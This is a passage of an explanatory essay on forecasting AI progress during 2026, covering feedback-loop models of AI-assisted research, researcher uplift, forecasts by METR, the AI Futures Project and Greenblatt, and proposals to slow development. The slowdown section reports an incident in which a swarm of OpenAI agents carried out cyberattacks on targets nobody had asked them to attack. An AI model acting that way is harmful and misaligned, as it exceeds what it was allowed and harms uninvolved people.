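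$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T_{\text{last}}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

When *r* is above 1, doubling research input more than doubles efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
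|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 32 years | 49 years |
| 0.8 | 7 months | 12 months | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2 years |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | 1.2 years |

An *r* slightly above 1 makes little difference at first. With an *r* of 1.2, five doublings take about six months less than with an *r* of exactly 1. Explosive progress requires a much higher *r* or many more doublings, and *r* should eventually fall as methods approach whatever limits exist.

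Published estimates fall both above and below 1. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records. Davidson's estimate for AI software, published by Forethought in 2025, was centred on 1.2 but ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, the top and bottom rows of the table. In 2023 he had estimated a roughly 65% chance that software progress would accelerate by itself, but he thought the acceleration wouldn't continue indefinitely.

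Another Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of human researchers grows. It concludes that software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which implies an *r* above 1. If so, the first AI systems that can fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power.

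The result depends heavily on what counts as research input. Suppose methods improve threefold a year while research staff grow by half. Methods then double 1.6 times a year and staff 0.6 times, so *r* is about 2.7. But laboratories were also buying more chips for experiments. If experiment compute grew 3.6-fold a year, then with Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, research input doubled about 1.15 times a year, and *r* is only about 1.4. Better AI directly increases only the labour part of that input, so with a fixed supply of chips, 1.4 must be multiplied by 0.55. This gives a little over 0.75, which is too low for progress to accelerate by itself.

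Training time is another obstacle, because a laboratory can fit only three or four of the largest runs into a year, one after another. It could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs, since a method that is twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time on the same chips. But it couldn't also use those gains to make the model more capable.

### What it takes to hold a doubled pace

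As Cotra points out, researcher uplift has to keep rising just to sustain a faster pace. The figures above give a rough idea of how fast it has to rise. Over the long run, methods can double *g* times a year, where

$$g = r \times \left[0.55\,(h + u) + 0.45\,c\right]$$

Here *h*, *u* and *c* are the numbers of yearly doublings in research staff, researcher uplift and experiment compute. If each year staff grow by half, experiment compute grows 3.6-fold and uplift stays constant, *g* is 1.6, the old pace. The next table shows what happens if uplift keeps growing, again assuming that methods supply half of overall progress.

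| Rate at which uplift grows | Where the rate comes from | Overall pace it can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | | 1x |
| 1.5-fold a year | METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.1x |
| 5-fold a year | Anthropic self-reports, March to autumn 2026 | 1.6x |
| 16-fold a year | Anthropic self-reports, February to April 2026 | Almost 2x |

Todd calculated the 16-fold rate from a rise in self-reported productivity gains, from twofold with Claude Opus 4.6 to fourfold with Mythos Preview, though he doubts the gains were that large. The fivefold rate compares that fourfold figure with the roughly twelvefold gain that Cotra says staff now report informally. Different people answered different questions, so these rates are little better than guesses.

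A steady doubling is demanding. If uplift is 10 now and has to grow 16-fold a year, it must reach 160 by late 2027. By then, AI would be doing almost all the research, including the parts it currently does badly.

If uplift rose high enough to double the overall pace and then stopped rising, the speed-up would fade quickly in this model. The pace would fall from 2x to about 1.4x in six months and 1.2x in a year. Two years would bring about 2.6 years of progress, close to the one-time jump in the first table. The speed-up would fade more slowly if adding researchers brings diminishing returns at any given moment, because it would then use up fewer ideas. Faster growth in experiment compute would also slow the fade.

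Patel, a podcaster, doesn't expect the ideas to run out soon. In his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI is especially good at combining ideas from neighbouring fields and at trying things persistently, and that AI research benefits from both. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas gives the example of the transformer, which he thinks people could have invented two years earlier because many of them had already identified its central mechanism, attention.

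If many such combinations remain untried, AI could make very fast progress for a while, but researchers can use up this backlog. It makes a large jump more likely, but it is much weaker evidence about the pace after the obvious combinations are gone, unless the improvements found along the way make AI much better at finding new ones.

### While people still do part of the work

People still do much of AI research, but the simple version of the feedback loop assumes that AI does all of it, so that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research labour. If AI instead does half the work, and human and AI labour combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal exponents, doubling AI labour multiplies total research labour by only the square root of 2, an increase of about 41%. For progress to accelerate by itself, *r* would then have to exceed 2 instead of 1. With a fixed supply of chips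 and Greenblatt's weights, it would have to exceed about 3.6, the top of Davidson's range.

The calculation understates the effect of partial automation, because a better model can also take over kinds of work that people used to do. When AI's share of the research is rising as fast as it did at Anthropic between February and August, each improvement in AI can add far more research labour than the calculation counts.

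Davidson thinks METR's assessment supports this. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the capability index during the acceleration, and this apparently produced much more extra research labour than he would have expected. He therefore thinks this part of the loop is much stronger than he previously believed. The inference depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the speed-up. He points out that someone who doubts that should instead conclude that a given amount of research effort yields more progress than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly.

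The gain may not repeat, though, because it came while AI was taking over coding and the running of experiments. Once AI does nearly all of that work, speeding it up further adds little, and more uplift has to come from choosing what to research and interpreting the results. The feedback from better AI to faster research weakens if AI remains poor at these tasks, but becomes stronger than ever if AI gets good at them, since people would no longer slow it down.

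### Cotra's argument for superintelligence within a year

Cotra argued on 6 November that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as before, and AI is the main reason they are still doing so.
2. Because research labour is only one of several inputs, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, perhaps by ten.
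3. As models keep improving, they will speed up researchers further.
4. That additional help will raise the overall pace again, which will bring still better models sooner.

The pace can rise extremely quickly on this argument because it depends on progress made, not on time passed. Suppose the pace is 2x today and doubles again after every *k* years' worth of progress. As progress speeds up, each doubling arrives sooner, and the pace would become infinite after

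$$t = \frac{k}{2 \ln 2} \text{ years}$$

If it takes two years' worth of progress to double the pace, the doubling happens in about 17 months; if it takes one year's worth, it happens in less than nine. The calculation shows how much the starting assumptions matter, although the infinite pace it eventually implies can't occur in reality. One could justify the two-year value by counting all of Anthropic's progress since October 2025. One could also argue for a lower value, because Claude led almost no research before February 2026, so less progress may have been enough to produce most of the effect. According to Lifland and colleagues, a simple model of Davidson's also gives superintelligence in around a year, but only if software progress can keep accelerating by itself.

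Cotra calls the estimate of ten very uncertain and says substantially more or less is plausible. She describes further speed-up as a reasonable default expectation, not a finding.

The argument is weakest in its step from one doubling to the next, because one doubling can't establish a pattern and diminishing returns are a reason to expect the next to be harder. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, expects that a 2x speed-up this year may lead to 4x and then 8x, and sees no strong reason to think research won't speed up further. By the formula for a sustained pace, uplift would have to rise very rapidly just to keep the present speed-up. If part of the speed-up came from extra experiment compute, as Tadepalli argues, the company would also have to keep adding chips faster than before.

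The objection that limited computing power will hold back progress is weaker over this period. Davidson originally thought METR's finding ruled out the strongest version, in which faster researchers achieve almost nothing unless compute growth speeds up too, but in a revised version of his post he says only that the finding counts against it. He finds it more plausible that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. Suppose the pace starts at 2x and doubles yearly until it reaches a cap of 6x, three times today's pace. Two years would still bring 8.3 years of progress instead of 8.7. Such a cap could prevent an intelligence explosion while barely reducing the error of a forecaster who had extended the latest year's trend.

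Davidson sees a bigger problem if many important methods only work at new scales, because AI researchers couldn't discover or use them without larger training runs. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no significant bottleneck in the year ahead and no strong diminishing returns. That is some evidence that the speed-up will compound, though METR wasn't confident about the bottlenecks.

Davidson concluded that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that it "could still go either way". Even without compounding, he expected progress to become two to three times as fast once AI fully automates AI research. The latest-year trend could therefore also prove too low because the pace rises a second time, years after the first, and then stays level.

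At a July 2025 workshop described by Toner and colleagues, most experts expected either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or a much earlier plateau. More data may not bring the two groups together, because they make different assumptions about how AI research works and could each fit the same new evidence into what they already believed. The workshop took place before the acceleration, but the disagreement has continued since. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

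### Slowing down on purpose

The pace could also fall because people decide to lower it. This cause is unrelated to diminishing returns, so a forecaster should treat it separately.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on making AI safe before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

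Under the plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to a limit, but they don't set one. Some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

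In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people directing it. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The researcher Paul Christiano has gone further, calling for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

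Even a short slowdown would have a large effect on a two-year forecast. If the pace stays at 2x for six months and an agreement then returns it to the old pace, the total is 2.5 years of progress, the same as from the one-time jump. If developers instead pause completely for a year and then resume at 2x, the total is two years. A forecast based on the old trend would then be right, but only because the pause happened to cancel the acceleration.

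A limit on the pace of research matters most if progress is compounding. If the pace would otherwise have started at 2x and doubled every year, holding it at 2x means that two calendar years bring four years' worth of progress at the original pace instead of 8.7. Rapid progress may also make governments more willing to act, which would make a deliberate slowdown most likely in the scenarios where forecasts would otherwise underpredict progress the most. But Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate research as fast as they can. A company that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead, in which case the best available model would improve almost as fast as before.

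Lifland and colleagues explicitly assume in their forecasts that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments imposed one, slower progress wouldn't show that the forecasters had overestimated what AI-assisted research can do. Anyone predicting what will actually happen also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown, which depends much more on politics than on any trend in AI.

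## What forecasters expected from AI-assisted research

Before METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled, several groups forecast how much AI would speed up AI research. Their forecasts are a better test than simple trend lines because the forecasters had considered this speedup.

### The odds of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published the pilot study mentioned earlier, with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years between the start of 2018 and 2024, which would mean progress three times as fast. METR defined the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model using the older methods,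 given about three months to adapt them. No benchmark works for models that differ so much, so participants had to imagine a panel of experts judging when two models had equal economic value.

The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked how these answers would change if AI reached certain results by 2027. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely change, at 20.5%. Neither group would change its forecast much if AI beat people at RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning tasks, because many participants already expected that to happen. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain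 much more sceptical.

The medians are fragile because they come from 18 participants who sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The question is also an imperfect test of views on AI-assisted research, because it covers the speed of progress but not its causes.

The early baseline makes the threshold easier to reach than it sounds. Epoch AI found that growth in its capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI-assisted research. METR measured the later acceleration against a period that began around then. If index points are a fair guide to effective compute, the two speedups multiply, so Anthropic's pace would be about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024 (1.9 × 1.9), and the pace for all developers about 2.7 times (1.9 × 1.4). The index covers only the last part of the 2018–2024 baseline, and the faster pace would have to last two years.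 But the event could happen with little further acceleration, and reasoning models would account for about half of the total speedup.

The month-long projects are a better test. If the time horizon METR measures keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach one working month by about September 2027. However, that trend comes from tasks with checkable answers, and the pilot specified open-ended ones.

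### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey in November and December 2025 was about AI research. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert thought the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

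The five-year forecast came true within weeks, but it missed by less than that suggests. The benchmark had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant five correct answers. A reader pointed out in a comment on the results that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each. Together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI. The forecast was still too low, but AI-assisted research probably contributed little to the error, since GPT-5.2 came out before AI was leading even 1% of the research at Anthropic.

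In the panel's spring 2026 survey on time horizons, the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's older trend. By the time of the survey, METR's newer estimates pointed to a doubling time of about half that. So the median forecast didn't allow for the faster trend that was already visible, let alone for further speedup from AI-assisted research.

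The longer-range forecasts were even more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours, and the median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. If that took until 2030, each doubling would last between 18 and 23 months, far slower than any trend METR has reported.

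METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success, so it can't directly test these forecasts of the 80% horizon. But the 80% horizon had reached 3.1 hours by May. By the end of 2026, it would be a little under seven hours even at the old pace, and about 14 hours at the newer one. These projections may be too high because their starting point, Mythos Preview, may have been above the trend, but the year-end forecast of 3.4 hours is almost certainly much too low.

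### Models with a term for AI's help

*AI 2027* explicitly included AI-assisted research in its forecasts. The host of AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) describes the scenario as a story with numerical forecasts behind it. One of these is a multiplier for how much faster AI makes methods improve, which the scenario set at 1.5 for early 2026 and had rise steeply as AI took over coding and then research. To convert this multiplier into overall progress, the summary in *AI 2027* assumes that methods supply about half of AI progress. If methods improved ten times as fast, overall progress would then be about five times as fast, even with no growth in computing power.

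The team, now called the AI Futures Project, later built a more detailed model. It calculates effective compute from computing power, human research labour and better methods. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding and, later, its research taste improves. Both add to research labour, so methods improve faster and effective compute grows further.

The hard part is deciding how capable AI has to be for each stage. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally placed this milestone by time horizon, but nobody knows which time horizon it corresponds to. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times as fast AI makes software engineers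 at AI companies. They also gave a simple version for coding uplift:

$$U(t) = 1 + (U_0 - 1) \times 2^{t/d}$$

*U*₀ is the present uplift and *d* is how long the gain, uplift minus 1, takes to double. If the milestone corresponds to an uplift of *U*\*, it arrives after

$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. These estimates put the milestone 21 months away, in May 2028. The table keeps the milestone uplift at 20 and varies the other two estimates.

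| Present coding uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Months to Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (from Anthropic staff surveys) | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff's own estimate) | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |

The calculation is easy to check and shows how much the date depends on staff surveys. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the starting point is too high.

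Until August, the full model assumed that today's pace of progress was the pace people would have achieved without AI. The team concluded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this was increasingly false and would make predicted dates too early, because the model added AI's help to a trend that already included some. They also changed the model so that better methods take effect only after a new training run, which made extremely rapid progress less likely.

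With the same model, the three forecasters still reached very different conclusions about the Automated Coder in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in the spring, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). All three forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically feasible.

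### The revisions of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, their most aggressive set. If METR is right, they underpredicted AI's help even though they modelled it explicitly.

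They responded by moving their forecasts much earlier. They now focus on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably arrive in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

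| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste improves at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Rising research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff's reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

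The dates are close together, but they aren't independent, because every method relies on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR overestimated AI's contribution, several of these dates are too early.

The first row also treats a 1.7-fold speed-up as correct, because it keeps only the simulations that match that number, even though METR's estimate is very uncertain and the model had given the result a low probability. If a forecaster gives a speed-up this large a 4% chance beforehand, and thinks METR's finding is ten times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't, the chance should rise to 29%. It passes 50% only if the finding is more than 24 times as likely. The forecaster could reasonably trust the old model less than this calculation assumes, but then its other predictions deserve less trust too. Lifland and colleagues looked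 for the source of the error and couldn't reach strong conclusions.

The new estimate is also hard to reconcile with their own earlier assessment. In August they judged that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, with AI's contribution to research among the measures furthest behind. By November they estimated that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within a few months or one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

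### Greenblatt's forecast for 2026

Greenblatt's forecast, reported by Mowshowitz, comes closest to a direct test. It put the speed-up in 2026 at only 1.15 to 1.3 times, whereas METR found a doubling. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, but it gave no number that could be scored.

Comparing 2 with 1.3 overstates the forecast error, because METR's doubling includes every cause, while Greenblatt's speed-ups normally compare a company with the same company without AI's help. The comparable figure is the part METR attributes to AI, about 1.7. METR also studied only one company, so the all-developer figure of 1.4 is a fairer starting point for a forecast about the whole field, though METR estimated AI's share only at Anthropic. The table shows the speed-up from AI alone under different readings, using METR's 80% attribution and the 44% implied by Tadepalli's argument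 about experiment compute.

| Overall pace | If AI caused 80% of the increase | If AI caused 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (METR's main index result) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the main interval) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |

On METR's main figures the forecast was clearly too low, but half of the cells fall within Greenblatt's range.

An October reading is also too high a standard if Greenblatt meant the average for the year, because AI's contribution grew so much during 2026. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 as a possible figure for May. If the speed-up was 1.1 in January, rose steadily to 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, and then stayed there, the average for 2026 would be about 1.4, only slightly above the range.

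Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers evidence that the forecast was not too low at all. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. According to the survey, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Greenblatt's formula turns the first answer into an uplift. If losing a fraction *f* of compute is as bad as losing the better AI, then

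$$L = (1 - f)^{-0.45/0.55}$$

and 30% gives about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that this speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. An uplift of 7, by contrast, would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI, which Tadepalli doubts its researchers would accept.

Asking people what they would give up is a good idea because it makes them compare AI with something whose value they know. Tadepalli also suspects that people who say they are 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive. But the OpenAI question asked for a comparison with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. If GPT-5.2 already gave researchers an uplift of 1.5, the total uplift would be about 2 and the overall speed-up about 1.2 to 1.3. That speed-up is well within Greenblatt's range and well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Differences between the two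 companies may also explain some of the gap.

Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low for Anthropic by the autumn, but it may turn out to have been about right for the whole field over all of 2026. Davidson hadn't expected a speed-up as large as the one METR reported either. So the surprise was widespread among people who had taken AI-accelerated AI research seriously, but it was a response to one estimate, and most of them can't see the evidence behind that estimate.

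### Forecasts that expected too much

Forecasters have also overpredicted AI progress. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a fifth of the expected gain. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, participants in a separate forecasting survey predicted a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. *AI 2027* also predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, four months early, and that China would combine its AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this in August. The scenario slightly underpredicted revenue, and the survey's participants underpredicted it by half.

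Greenblatt expected faster AI progress in 2025 than occurred. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes arguments for very fast progress that year, which could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. The arguments were that companies were scaling up reinforcement learning enormously and getting their large training runs to work. Progress did speed up, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days compared with 210 historically, but there were no very large jumps. Greenblatt then underestimated progress in 2026, possibly by overcorrecting for the disappointing results of 2025.

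In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explains the next revision by citing a substantial increase in training compute expected during 2026 and bigger gains than previously thought from scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work on long tasks. Neither requires AI to do any research, so attributing every low forecast for 2026 to AI-assisted research would credit it with gains from scaffolding and larger training runs.

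Anthropic may have been the most overoptimistic forecaster. It predicted that "powerful AI", its chief executive's term for systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, could arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt states the prediction precisely enough to test and explains why it is unlikely to come true. AI has since outdone the best human mathematicians on several famous problems, so the prediction now looks less far-fetched. But in August Claude still did none of the measured kinds of research at Anthropic entirely on its own, and early 2027 is only a few months away.

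The new forecasts for 2027 may also be overpredictions. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and doesn't show how quickly such AI would become superhuman at everything else, where data may be harder to collect. Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind has caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public models, which is surprising if better internal AI gives the leaders a growing advantage. This is only moderate evidence, since Google has enormous computing power and also uses AI in its research. Mowshowitz, who thinks forecasters should have moved their dates forward months earlier, still gives the Superhuman AI Researcher less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

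### How a forecaster can allow for it

A forecaster can start by fitting the old and recent trends separately. At the old rate, Anthropic's capability index would gain 31 points in two years. At the faster rate that Anthropic estimated in April, taking Claude Opus 4.5 as the turning point, it would gain 58. The 27-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The forecast depends mostly on whether the recent pace lasts, which a single line through all the data would hide. A forecaster who uses the recent trend shouldn't also add the effect of today's AI help, for the same reason that the AI Futures Project changed its model.

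The next step is to give the future pace its own probability distribution. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away on the old trend, and the forecaster assigns these probabilities:

| Pace compared with the old trend | Probability | Months to milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 24 |
| 1.4 | 30% | 17 |
| 1.9 | 40% | 13 |
| 3 | 20% | 8 |

The average of the last column is 14.2 months, but the average pace of 1.88 would put the milestone only 12.8 months away. The two differ because a drop in pace delays the milestone by more than an equal rise brings it forward. Using only the average pace therefore makes the expected date too early. It also leaves out the 10% chance that nothing changes, which matters to anyone who would lose money or credibility by acting too soon.

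Forecasts about open-ended research should assign more probability to the slower paces than forecasts about coding benchmarks do, because most of the evidence for a faster pace comes from tasks with checkable answers.

Conditional forecasts help when people disagree about several things at once. Participants in the pilot study estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration if AI mastered month-long projects. Their answers showed that the superforecasters' doubts were partly about whether AI would get that far. A forecaster can break up their own forecast in the same way. For example, they might see a 40% chance that AI will handle such projects by the end of 2027. If they give a certain milestone a 50% chance a year later if AI succeeds and a 10% chance if it doesn't, their overall forecast for the milestone is 26%. Once they know whether AI succeeded, they should move the forecast to 50%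 or 10%, which leaves less room to reinterpret the evidence.

The last method is to decide in advance which indicators would change the forecast:

| Indicator | Would support a lasting speed-up from AI | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of new models on a capability index | The gap above the old trend keeps widening | Scores run parallel to the old trend |
| Experiment compute, by quarter | It grows at its usual rate while progress stays fast | It grew much faster during the acceleration |
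| What researchers would give up to keep AI | They would give up much more each time a company asks | Their answers barely change |
| Share of research that AI leads | It passes half by mid-2027 | It stalls well below half |
| Open-ended research projects | AI output becomes good enough to use | AI improves only on checkable work |

The fourth row has a date because Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures. He found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. These dates make his projection one of the few claims about AI-assisted research that people can check soon, provided Anthropic keeps publishing the figures.

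Indicators still need careful wording. In mid-2026, Cotra thought events had already disproved her January forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but when she scored it for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the result less clear-cut. An indicator such as "AI leads the research" is even more ambiguous, so a forecaster should specify who will measure it, at which company and against what baseline.
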